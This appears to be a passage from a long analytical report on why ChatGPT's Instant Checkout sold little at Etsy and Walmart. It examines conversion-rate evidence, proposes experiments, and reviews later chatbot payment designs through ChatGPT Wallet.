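The few people who came to Etsy through AI services seem to have been interested in buying. Patel Goyal said that they were more intent on buying and placed larger orders, and that a meaningful share were former customers who had stopped shopping on Etsy. But they could have paid on Etsy's website, so their orders are weak evidence about the Instant Checkout button.

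It is also unclear how often shoppers saw the button. In Retail Brew's *Etsy launches ChatGPT app, tests AI search agent to help with gifting* (2026), Etsy's product chief, Rafe Colburn, says the site has 130 million items. If "millions" of buyable items meant five million, fewer than 4% of Etsy's listings had a button. The true share may have been much higher, since Etsy automatically enrols sellers in the advertising programme that made them eligible. But in Modern Retail's first-week searches, many Etsy results had a link and no button.

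A listing also had to appear in ChatGPT's results before anyone could buy it. Jennifer Cupp, who sells paintings on Etsy, uploaded a picture of one to ChatGPT and asked it to find that product or something similar, but Cupp's listing did not come up. This is only one seller's test, but it illustrates why a catalogue of millions of listings doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will often show users something they can buy.

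Colburn has given the best on-record account of what Etsy's shoppers did. Colburn told Retail Brew in May 2026, when asked about the end of Instant Checkout, that most shoppers had also wanted to visit Etsy's website and look at the items more closely. This agrees with the unnamed source who said that OpenAI's users researched products but didn't buy them. Colburn is a named executive whose company could see both its visits from ChatGPT and its orders.

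Colburn gave no figures either, and some of those people must have clicked through because the product had no "Buy" button.

Shoppers may also have clicked through because they wanted more detail, rather than because they didn't want to pay in a chatbot. Colburn said that Etsy's shoppers have always needed a lot of context, and some of it was missing from the chat. Bernice Ma, who makes wax seals, told Modern Retail that the "about" page and social media links in her Etsy shop did not appear in ChatGPT's results. Fran Hurst, who makes new jewellery from vintage parts, complained that AI consistently calls it vintage jewellery. A careful buyer would want to read Hurst's own description before paying. A familiar brand of vitamins requires less checking, so Etsy's shoppers may have been more inclined to click through than most people.

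### Walmart's trial and its conversion figure

Walmart's trial is more informative because the company reported a rate as well as a general impression of sales. Goodwin says in *Walmart*, a short Search Engine Land article, that the company offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025.

That is slightly more than a typical Walmart supercentre stocks, but a tiny part of what Walmart sells online. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of the project, said on 4 March that a supercentre carries between 150,000 and 180,000 items and that Walmart's online marketplace, which includes other companies' goods, has almost half a billion (transcript, Walmart, *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026*, 2026). So only about 0.04% of the online range was available in the chat. Walmart presumably included many popular products, but anyone who asked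 for something unusual would probably still have had to click through.

Danker described the trial's results to WIRED in *Why Walmart and OpenAI Are Shaking Up Their Agentic Shopping Deal*, published on 18 March 2026. The fullest summary, PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next*, reports that products people could buy inside ChatGPT had conversion rates three times lower than products that required a click-out to Walmart's website. PPC Land gets at least one date wrong, putting the launch of Instant Checkout in November 2024, but its conversion figure matches Modern Retail's.

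The checkout's conversion rate counts purchases that people completed inside ChatGPT, from the selection of about 200,000 products. Walmart compared it with the rate for its other products, which ChatGPT users could buy only by following a link. A conversion rate is normally the share of people shown a product who go on to buy it, but Danker did not say in his published remarks whom Walmart counted in the denominator. He did not give the two rates either, so "three times lower" could mean 1% against 3%, or 0.1% against 0.3%.

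The choice of denominator could reverse the result. Suppose ChatGPT shows 1,000 people a product with a link, 100 of them click, and three buy it. A shop that counts only visitors to its website would report a conversion rate of 3%. Now suppose ChatGPT shows another 1,000 people the product with a "Buy" button, and ten buy it. If the shop divides those ten sales by everyone who saw the product, it gets 1%. The checkout's conversion rate would be a third of the website's, even though the checkout sold more than three times as much.

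Walmart's figure could instead understate how badly the checkout performed. ChatGPT contacts a shop's server only once a shopper opens the checkout, so Walmart may have counted only people who had already tapped "Buy". Those people should be much more likely to complete a purchase than people who had only followed a link, but the figure would mean they were three times less likely to do so.

Walmart and OpenAI may well have used the same denominator for both groups, since that is the obvious way to compare them, but outsiders can't confirm this from what the companies have published.

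### How the difference in products could distort the figure

The two groups also contained different products. Televisions, for example, required a click-out because Walmart already knew that selling them one at a time caused problems. According to PPC Land, a customer who bought a television without a reminder to add HDMI cables would find setup frustrating.

Walmart's trial therefore did not compare the same products sold both ways, as a controlled experiment would have. MarTech's *Walmart says ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than its own website* overlooks this when it says that moving the checkout into the AI interface "reduced conversion rates by about 66%". The trial would support that claim only if the products and shoppers in the two groups had been alike. Goodwin's headline, "ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than website", also makes it easy to miss that the two groups contained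 different products.

The checkout itself could have very different effects and still produce a threefold gap. In the invented examples below, the checkout sells only everyday goods, and 1% of the people shown them buy. In the click-out group, one-third of people see everyday goods and two-thirds see goods that need research, such as televisions. Overall, 3% of the click-out group buys in both rows.

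| Effect of the checkout on everyday goods | Everyday goods, in the chat | Everyday goods, by click-out | Researched goods, by click-out | Click-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Cuts purchases to a sixth | 1% | 6% | 1.5% | 3% |

In the first row, the difference in products explains the whole gap, and people buy everyday goods equally often through a link and through the checkout. In the second row, the mix of products hides half of the checkout's harm to sales, because everyday goods sell six times better through a link than through the checkout.

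There are reasons to expect some bias in each direction. The checkout may look worse than it was if the click-out group contained more of the products that people like to discuss with a chatbot. Danker described a similar preference in Walmart's *ICR Conference* (2026), the transcript of a talk on 13 January. He said customers were using ChatGPT and similar services less for regular shopping than for things they bought rarely and needed to explore, such as a television that would fit a particular wall. Kaiser and Schulze's earlier finding that visitors from ChatGPT did relatively well on websites in complex categories also fits this pattern.

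Walmart may also have counted a click-out as successful if the customer bought anything at all. If someone followed a link to a lamp but bought groceries instead, that would count as a sale, whereas a shopper in the chat could buy only the item on display. This is speculation, but retailers often measure their websites this way.

On the other hand, Walmart seems to have excluded some of the products least suited to the checkout. If it chose goods that were easy to buy on their own, the checkout should have had an advantage. Televisions are also expensive, and a smaller share of people who look at an expensive product usually buy it. Both factors would make the checkout look better than it was.

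We can't tell which of these biases was larger without the sales data. The product mix would have to differ a lot to create a threefold gap on its own, so the checkout probably sold the same goods less well than links would have. The size of that effect is much less certain.

### What people bought and why they feared five boxes

Vitamin and protein supplements were the two products people bought most from Walmart in ChatGPT. Danker told the Morgan Stanley conference that the conversation had "probably" started with someone who had just begun taking GLP-1 weight-loss drugs and wanted to know what to expect. ChatGPT would suggest changes in diet, including more protein, and the person would then buy some.

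Danker was partly guessing about the conversation. The sales he described almost certainly came through Instant Checkout, although he attributed them to Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, and Digital Commerce 360 (2026) repeated this. Later in the same talk, he said that the version then available was "native checkout", meaning Instant Checkout, and that Sparky would replace it within a month. PPC Land's summary of the WIRED interview also lists supplements among the best sellers in Instant Checkout.

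Automotive, beauty, home management, hardware and tools together made up more than half of Instant Checkout orders. The other items that did well tended to be expensive enough to avoid extra delivery charges or fees for small orders. Groceries are missing from this list, although Walmart had advertised the partnership partly as a way to plan meals and restock the house.

Danker's examples from before the results came out already showed the problem with buying items one at a time. In Walmart's *FY '26 Buyside Investor Call* (2025), a transcript from 21 November, he described one person who asks ChatGPT how to get a wine stain out of a carpet and another who is planning a camping trip. The first needs a bottle of stain remover, but the second needs a tent, a lantern and food, which would have taken three separate purchases in Instant Checkout.

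Even the stain remover could be a poor purchase on its own. Suppose it costs $12, the shop charges $7 for delivery on orders under $35, and the customer already has $30 of goods in their cart on the shop's website. If they add the stain remover to the cart, they pay $42 with free delivery. If they buy it in ChatGPT, both orders are under $35 and they pay for delivery twice, so the same goods cost $56 and arrive in two deliveries.

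Danker thought customers had noticed this. He told WIRED that they feared they would receive "five boxes when they actually just want it all in one" and did not want to split one item from the others already in their cart. People might add peanut butter to the cart one day, aluminium foil the next and a birthday present just before they pay. In EMARKETER's *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky*, Danker gives the inability to buy more than one item at a time as the main reason for the low uptake.

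Danker had a motive for blaming the checkout, because Walmart was about to replace it with its own system, which would keep the customer's cart together. But he had made the same argument in January, two months before he disclosed the conversion figure, so he probably didn't think of it only after the poor result. He told the ICR conference that Walmart's customers very rarely buy just one item, that they fill their carts over several days, and that they constantly worry about how many extra boxes they are creating. He wasn't a neutral observer in January either, though, because he was promoting a similar arrangement with Google's Gemini.

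The pattern of sales gives his explanation some independent support. The items that sold well were often expensive enough to avoid the penalty for buying a single item. If people had mainly distrusted ChatGPT with their money, they should have been more willing to risk a small amount than a large one. This evidence is only suggestive, because Walmart has not published its sales by price and an item could clear a minimum order without being very expensive.

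Danker's explanation works less well for new customers. He said ChatGPT was bringing Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, and someone who has never shopped at Walmart has no half-filled cart to split. New customers might still dislike the fees or want several things at once. Walmart could test the explanation by comparing the conversion rates of new and existing customers. If splitting the cart was the main problem, existing customers should have been much less likely than new ones to use the button.

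PPC Land proposes a different reason, that shoppers trusted a payment system inside ChatGPT less than Walmart's own. That may be true, but Danker's reported remarks are about boxes and carts. The conversion figure alone doesn't show whether customers were afraid to enter a card number or wanted to add another item to their order.

### What the results do to each explanation

The Etsy and Walmart results both weaken the idea that a shortage of shops was the only reason people didn't buy. Walmart's result weakens it more because its conversion rate, if measured in the usual way, counts only people who were shown a product, so a shortage of other shops should not directly reduce it.

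A shortage of shops could still have lowered Walmart's conversion rate indirectly, because ChatGPT users who seldom saw a "Buy" button had little chance to get used to it.

The shortage of shops may also have been the main reason total sales were so low. If Walmart's figure is accurate and a better checkout would have tripled the share of people who bought, it would have turned 300 sales into 900. If only 1% of shopping conversations showed a buyable item, raising that to 10% would have turned 300 sales into 3,000 without any improvement to the checkout.

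But adding more shops would not have made the checkout worthwhile for them. With a conversion rate of 1% through the checkout and 3% through links, a shop that replaces its links with the checkout makes one sale for every three it would otherwise have made, and pays OpenAI a fee on that sale. If the Walmart figure holds for similar products, it is a better reason to stop offering the checkout than the small number of merchants is.

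It is harder to tell from the results whether Instant Checkout failed because shoppers did not want to pay in a chatbot. Both companies found that people were more inclined to go to the website, which fits this explanation, as do the surveys of shoppers. However, neither company has reported that customers objected to paying in ChatGPT. Colburn said they wanted more detail, and Danker said they wanted to keep their items in one cart, both of which a better version of the checkout could have offered.

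Walmart's trial most strongly supports the explanation that the checkout itself was poor. Danker identified a specific fault, described it before he released the figure, and reported a sales pattern that roughly fits it. OpenAI's explanation that the first version lacked flexibility is also consistent with this.

Etsy is the main difficulty for that view. Etsy sellers ship their own goods, so items from different sellers arrive in separate packages even if the customer buys them together. The most common search on Etsy is "gift", according to Colburn, and gift shoppers often want one item. The one-item limit should have bothered these shoppers much less than it bothered people placing a weekly Walmart order, but Etsy did not sell much through Instant Checkout either. If the checkout was the main problem at both companies, it must have had different faults at each, such as too little information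 about handmade goods at Etsy and no shared cart at Walmart.

### An experiment that could separate them

OpenAI and Walmart could have settled much of this by randomly assigning users to three groups and offering each group a different way to buy the same products. Whenever ChatGPT showed one of those products, the first group would see a link to Walmart's website beside it, the second would see the one-item checkout, and the third would see a checkout in the chat that included the customer's existing Walmart cart, membership and delivery benefits.

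The companies would then record whether each person shown a product bought it from Walmart within a week, whether in the chat, in Walmart's app or on its website. They would include all three because someone might see the stain remover in ChatGPT and add it to their cart the next day. The results below are invented, but they show how the outcome would differ under each explanation.

| If the main cause was | Link | One-item checkout | Checkout with the full cart |
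|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to pay in a chatbot | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| The one-item limit and missing benefits | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Only the difference in Walmart's products | 3% | 3% | 3% |

A real result would probably fall between these rows. If the full-cart checkout reached 2%, for instance, the missing features would account for half the gap, and the rest would probably be due to reluctance or some fault the new version had not fixed.

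Testing how the shortage of shops affected purchases would require a separate experiment. OpenAI could show "Buy" buttons on 5% of products to some users and on 50% to others, again assigned at random. If the shortage only limited what people could buy, the second group would make about ten times as many purchases, with the same conversion rate for each buyable product. If people also needed to see the button often before they felt comfortable using it, the second group's conversion rate would be higher too, although this difference might take months to appear.

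Neither test would have needed many people compared with the number who use ChatGPT. With true conversion rates of 1% and 3%, about 800 people in each group would give the companies an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 0.1% and 0.3%, they would need about 8,000 in each.

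## Whether later ways of paying through chatbots support these explanations

The closest substitute for such an experiment is the series of other ways to buy what ChatGPT recommends that OpenAI and its partners introduced from March 2026. Each removed some of the faults that people had blamed for Instant Checkout's failure. If sales rose after a fault was removed, that would be evidence that the fault had mattered. But each new design changed several things at once, and the companies have released few sales figures. Without those figures, the launches are evidence only of what the companies believe.

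| Arrangement | Who runs the checkout | What a shop has to do | Basket | Where the customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout (September 2025) | ChatGPT displays it, and the shop calculates the total and charges the customer | Connect through ACP and get OpenAI's approval | One item | In the chat |
| Shopify stores (March 2026) | The shop, on Shopify's software | Nothing | Anything that shop sells | On the shop's site, which opens inside ChatGPT's mobile app or in a new tab |
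| Walmart's Sparky (March 2026) | Walmart | Build its own ChatGPT app | Several items, with a lasting basket planned | In Walmart's app inside ChatGPT |
| Visa link (June 2026) | Not settled at the announcement | Accept Visa, potentially | Not settled | Not settled |
| ChatGPT Wallet (November 2026) | The shop | Let AI agents use its site | Probably whatever the site allows | On the shop's site, through an agent |

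### Shopify's stores inside ChatGPT

Digital Commerce 360 describes a LinkedIn video from 24 March in which Finkelstein demonstrated Shopify's new arrangement. A shopper asks for a recommendation, and ChatGPT shows products from Shopify's catalogue. When the shopper picks one, the merchant's own mobile store opens in a browser window over the chat. On a computer, the store opens in a separate tab.

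The shortage of shops in ChatGPT then almost ended. Three weeks after Finkelstein counted about a dozen merchants, OpenAI quoted Mani Fazeli, a Shopify vice-president, saying that millions were "open for business in ChatGPT". According to Modern Retail, Shopify listed these merchants' products by default and they did not need to build a ChatGPT app, so they had not all decided to join.

The speed of the change suggests that connecting merchants to the checkout had been a bigger obstacle than getting their products into ChatGPT. It is much weaker evidence of whether merchants wanted to be there, because a shop owner who never opened the settings page counts as taking part.

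Shopify's arrangement also addresses most of the complaints about flexibility. Merchants can offer subscriptions, bundles and their own prices. Customers can buy several items from a store in one order, and can use Shop Pay if they have saved their details with it. The Paypers, a payments news site, adds that merchants keep their pricing rules, checkout settings and customer data. Because customers use the shop's own checkout, the merchant also remains responsible for sales tax.

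Someone who wants a candle from one store and a vase from another still has to pay twice and may pay for delivery twice. A shopper who has never used Shop Pay may have to type in an address and card number on an unfamiliar site. Removing those steps was the main attraction of Instant Checkout. The Keyword, a technology news site, calls the loss of the in-chat purchase the trade-off for giving merchants back their checkout.

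If Shopify's sales through ChatGPT rose sharply after March, at least three explanations would fit: there were more shops, the checkout was more flexible, and people were paying the merchant instead of paying in a chat. A total for all merchants could not separate these effects. Comparing the same merchants before and after the change would at least remove the effect of having more shops. Shopify could make this comparison for any merchant that had sold through Instant Checkout, since its software records which orders come from ChatGPT.

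Finkelstein gave no sales figures in March. He urged merchants to act early partly because "the volume is coming", which implies that most of it had not yet arrived.

### Walmart's own assistant

Walmart's replacement for Instant Checkout comes closest to testing Danker's complaint that customers did not want to buy one item separately from the rest of their basket. The replacement is a ChatGPT app that uses Walmart's existing assistant, Sparky, and lets customers pay through their linked Walmart accounts. According to Forrester, Walmart also wanted the basket to keep its contents between visits.

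In the earlier example, a customer with $30 of goods waiting at Walmart could then add a $12 bottle of stain remover from ChatGPT and get everything in one delivery. This removes the one-item limit and, if the shared basket works as planned, the fear of receiving five separate boxes. It is less useful to the new customers ChatGPT was bringing in, because they have no account to link or existing basket to add to.

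By one early figure, users in a trial of Sparky in ChatGPT converted at roughly 70% of the rate of people using Walmart's website directly. Forrester reports this figure secondhand, citing The Tech Buzz, a technology news site, which attributes it to Walmart.

Sparky's apparently large improvement on Instant Checkout, whose conversion rate was a third of the website's, is uncertain because Walmart compared the two with different groups. It compared Instant Checkout with people who followed a link from ChatGPT, and Sparky with people who used its website directly.

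If 3% of the people who click through from ChatGPT buy something, Instant Checkout's rate would be 1%. Sparky's rate would then be 2.1%, about double Instant Checkout's, if the website's direct users also buy 3% of the time. If they buy only 1.5% of the time, Sparky's rate would be 1.05%, barely higher than Instant Checkout's.

Adobe's data suggests an answer in between. If the 31% advantage that AI visitors had during the 2025 holiday season also held at Walmart, its direct users would buy about 2.3% of the time and Sparky's rate would be about 1.6%. On these assumptions, Walmart's new design closed a little under a third of the gap in purchase rates between the old checkout and a link. This is a rough inference from a second-hand figure, but it fits the idea that the one-item checkout was only part of the problem.

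Another Walmart figure is even less useful here. PPC Land quotes David Guggina, the head of Walmart's US business, saying that Sparky's users spend about 35% more per order than other shoppers. Most Sparky users were presumably on Walmart's own site or app. People with long shopping lists may also be more likely to ask an assistant for help, in which case Sparky did not cause the larger orders.

Good results from Sparky would not settle the main disagreement. Its users get a shared basket and also pay Walmart through a Walmart account, so if they bought more than Instant Checkout's users had, the reason could be either the basket or the familiar payment system. Poor results would also be hard to interpret, because EMARKETER found Sparky "not yet fully reliable" when the app launched.

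The app model does little to fix the shortage of shops, because a small seller, unlike a large retailer, probably can't afford to build its own interface. Most retailers' apps also seemed to send customers to the retailers' own sites to pay, so they don't test whether people will pay inside ChatGPT.

### Rival checkouts in Copilot and Gemini

Microsoft's Copilot Checkout is the closest thing to a second attempt at Instant Checkout. Microsoft launched it in the United States on 8 January 2026, while Instant Checkout was still running. The customer pays without leaving the chat, the shop remains the merchant of record, and Etsy's sellers were among the first to take part. Forrester reports that Copilot Checkout uses ACP and Stripe's Shared Payment Token for shops that connect through Stripe.

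According to Microsoft Advertising's *Conversations that Convert* (2026), Shopify merchants would join automatically unless they opted out within a set period, while other shops had to apply. Shops could also connect through PayPal. The launch partners included Urban Outfitters, Anthropologie and Ashley Furniture, and Microsoft initially charged no equivalent of OpenAI's 4% fee.

If Finkelstein's count of a dozen Shopify merchants covered all chatbots, Copilot had few of them in early March. But when Shopify announced its new arrangement later that month, The Paypers reported that thousands were already active on Copilot. It is unclear whether all of them could take payment in the chat, because The Paypers also reported that Shop Pay, which would enable this, was still to come. If they could, OpenAI gave up just as the technical obstacles were easing, and a low fee and automatic enrolment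 were enough to bring many merchants into a chatbot.

Microsoft's published sales figures for Copilot come from internal data from August 2025, five months before Copilot Checkout existed, so the customers must have paid somewhere else. Microsoft says that shopping journeys involving Copilot led to 53% more purchases within 30 minutes than journeys without it, and that those with a clear intention to shop were 194% more likely to end in a purchase. These differences may partly reflect that people who consult an assistant about a product are already closer to buying.

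Google's Universal Commerce Protocol gives retailers more of what they said Instant Checkout lacked. Google announced it in January 2026 with Etsy, Shopify, Target, Wayfair and Walmart as partners. It lets people buy with Google Pay in the Gemini app or in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Google Pay users already have a card saved, whereas most ChatGPT users had none on file.

Gap preferred Google's protocol because it gave merchants more control, but the published summaries do not specify which controls mattered. Judging by the timing, the most likely ones are the shopping basket and loyalty-account link that Google had just added, because a clothing chain wants customers to buy several items together and collect points.

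Gap's choice supports the explanation that retailers wanted flexibility, but it isn't evidence that shoppers wanted it too. Axios reasonably called it an early test of whether shoppers would change their behaviour.

Walmart also seems to have objected less to customers paying in a chatbot than to how OpenAI designed it. PPC Land reports that Walmart's agreement with Google lets people link their Walmart accounts and buy without leaving Gemini. Axios, however, lists Walmart among the retailers that want customers to browse in a chat and then pay on the retailer's own site. The two ways of paying are harder to tell apart when a retailer's app runs inside the chatbot.

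Pasilobus' *Your Shopify Store Is Now Inside ChatGPT*, a guide on a minor site, reports that by the autumn Shopify merchants could let customers pay directly inside Gemini, AI Mode, Copilot and Meta's services, while ChatGPT still sent shoppers to the merchant's store. If this is right, Shopify's systems can support payment in a chat, and the failure to add its merchants to Instant Checkout was due to timing or OpenAI's choices.

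The strongest evidence that people will pay in a chatbot comes from China. Forrester reports that Alipay's AI payment service had handled 120 million transactions by 13 February 2026. Most came from Alibaba's chatbot, Qwen, where people mainly bought food and drink from Alibaba's own delivery service. Qwen reportedly had 300 million monthly users, far fewer than ChatGPT had each week.

Reluctance to pay in a chatbot is therefore not universal. But Alibaba had an advantage over OpenAI because it owned or had close ties to the chatbot, the shop and a widely used payment service. Buying a cup of tea also takes much less research than buying a television, and people are used to ordering tea from an app. The transaction count also doesn't show how many customers came for a discount. Qwen's figures suggest that a chatbot checkout can work when it has plenty to sell and is linked to a payment service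 its customers already use, but they are weak evidence about Americans buying handmade vases.

### Visa's link with ChatGPT

Instant Checkout, Copilot Checkout and Google's protocol all require shops to connect to the chatbot, directly or through a company such as Shopify. In June 2026, OpenAI and Visa announced a design that might not need this connection. According to ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026), an Associated Press story, an AI agent could potentially buy from any merchant that accepts Visa. Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, gave the example of ChatGPT finding and buying wireless headphones for a customer who wants a pair for under $150.

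The Associated Press wrote as if this were already possible, but Visa and OpenAI had mostly announced the groundwork. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that the companies did not yet know exactly what users would see. Users would be able to cap their spending, restrict which merchants an agent could buy from and require approval for purchases. Visa would handle fraud checks, refunds and chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a disputed payment.

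Under this design, shops would not have to be signed up one at a time, and Visa's role in refunds might reassure shoppers who worried about getting help. But it would also give shoppers a new reason to worry, because the agent might buy the wrong thing. A customer who wanted over-ear headphones and received earbuds would need to return them, and the bank might have to decide whether the customer had authorised the order.

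The Associated Press also said that merchants had stayed out of Instant Checkout because they found the 4% fee too expensive, but it named no merchant or source for this. The apparent shortage of Shopify merchants on Copilot in early March is still evidence against that explanation. Visa and OpenAI did not say what merchants would pay under the new system.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Wallet lets an AI agent pay on a shop's existing website. It works at first with "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, and only for Pro subscribers in the United States aged 18 or over with an eligible US card.

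To buy six dinner plates and a serving bowl through ChatGPT Wallet, a shopper adds a card once and asks the agent to order them. When the order is ready, the shopper checks the items, the total and the card, and approves it with a fingerprint or Face ID. The card network then issues a substitute card with its own number, expiry date and security code. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) says each substitute is specific to one purchase. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details.

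Wallet's substitute card is relevant to the shortage of shops because it has the same parts as an ordinary card, so a shop's normal payment page can presumably take it. Shops needed the right software to accept Stripe's Shared Payment Token. OpenAI stressed in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that businesses could accept Wallet payments "with their existing systems".

Instant Checkout included only shops that had joined, whereas Wallet can be used at any shop whose website doesn't block agents. Some large companies do block them. Amazon prevents outside agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced two days before Wallet's launch that it would stop them from booking tickets. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, adds that Amazon acted against Meta's Muse assistant almost as soon as the assistant began shopping there.

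Other shops may block agents by accident. Fraud-detection software can mistake an agent for a criminal, because both may behave unlike ordinary customers at checkout. The shop then declines or cancels a genuine order. OpenAI is working on this with four fraud-prevention companies, including Forter, and with payment companies such as Stripe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that OpenAI's new guide for businesses also covers how to let agents through firewalls and upload product feeds. OpenAI still wants shops' product data, although they no longer have to build a checkout for ChatGPT.

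Wallet avoids several other faults of Instant Checkout. Judging by how the system works, an agent on the shop's own site should be able to put several items in a basket and enter a coupon. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), businesses keep control of prices, delivery, returns and customer service, and customers keep their card's rewards and its protection if an item is defective. OpenAI takes no share of sales for now, which removes the 4% fee. The launch coverage does not make clear whether an agent can use a customer's existing account with a shop. If it can't, it still has no access to the customer's half-filled basket or loyalty points.

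Wallet does least to address the possible explanation that people like to look around a shop before they pay. Someone who followed a link from ChatGPT could read the seller's description of a vase, whereas with Wallet an agent visits the shop and the customer sees a summary to approve. If Instant Checkout failed mainly because shoppers wanted more detail, as Etsy's Colburn suggested, they should be reluctant to use Wallet for the same kinds of product. They should be more willing to use it for things they have already chosen or buy regularly.

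Trust could also remain a problem. Wallet hides the card number from the agent, but customers still have to give their card to a service run by OpenAI. Steele points out that they have heard a lot about AI making things up, and about OpenAI's own models breaching other companies' security. A fingerprint check for every purchase may reassure them, but it slows the process, and OpenAI expects people eventually to approve purchases in advance by setting limits on spending, categories or time.

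### Why OpenAI returned to payments

OpenAI presented Wallet as a continuation of its work on product discovery. Chaya Nayak, who leads its payments products, told CNBC that Wallet was "the next step" and that OpenAI wanted to help people complete a purchase when they found something they were excited to buy. OpenAI made the same argument in its launch post, where it cited a larger audience than in 2025. It said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that many of them use it to research products and decide what to buy.

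Instant Checkout was based on similar reasoning, which also started from the number of people already shopping in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not offer evidence that these shoppers now wanted to pay there. It emphasised differences on the seller's side, in payment security and in how little businesses would need to change.

OpenAI returned to payments within eight months of withdrawing Instant Checkout, which suggests it had not concluded that people would never buy through a chatbot. It evidently thinks that any reluctance came from the old design or will fade. But OpenAI was also confident in September 2025, so its confidence is poor evidence about shoppers.

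OpenAI was also still working on discovery. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026), published two days before Wallet's launch, describes new tools that let businesses manage their profiles in ChatGPT and have agents answer customers' questions. OpenAI now seems to want to help people choose, let the shop run the sale, and supply the means of payment. This division of work avoids most of what made Instant Checkout hard to expand.

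Wallet's first results will be hard to interpret because so few people can use it. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, about 8% of its weekly audience, and Pro subscribers are only some of them. Luke Gebb of American Express told CNBC that the small start was intentional. Stripe's $20 million in orders from AI agents over the Black Friday weekend came two weeks after the launch, but that total does not separate out orders made through Wallet, if there were any.

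Pro subscribers are also unusual because they pay for OpenAI's most expensive individual plan and are probably more comfortable with AI than most people. If even they rarely let an agent pay, the case that shoppers are reluctant to buy through ChatGPT will look much stronger. Heavy use would be less conclusive, because the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free might not behave the same way.
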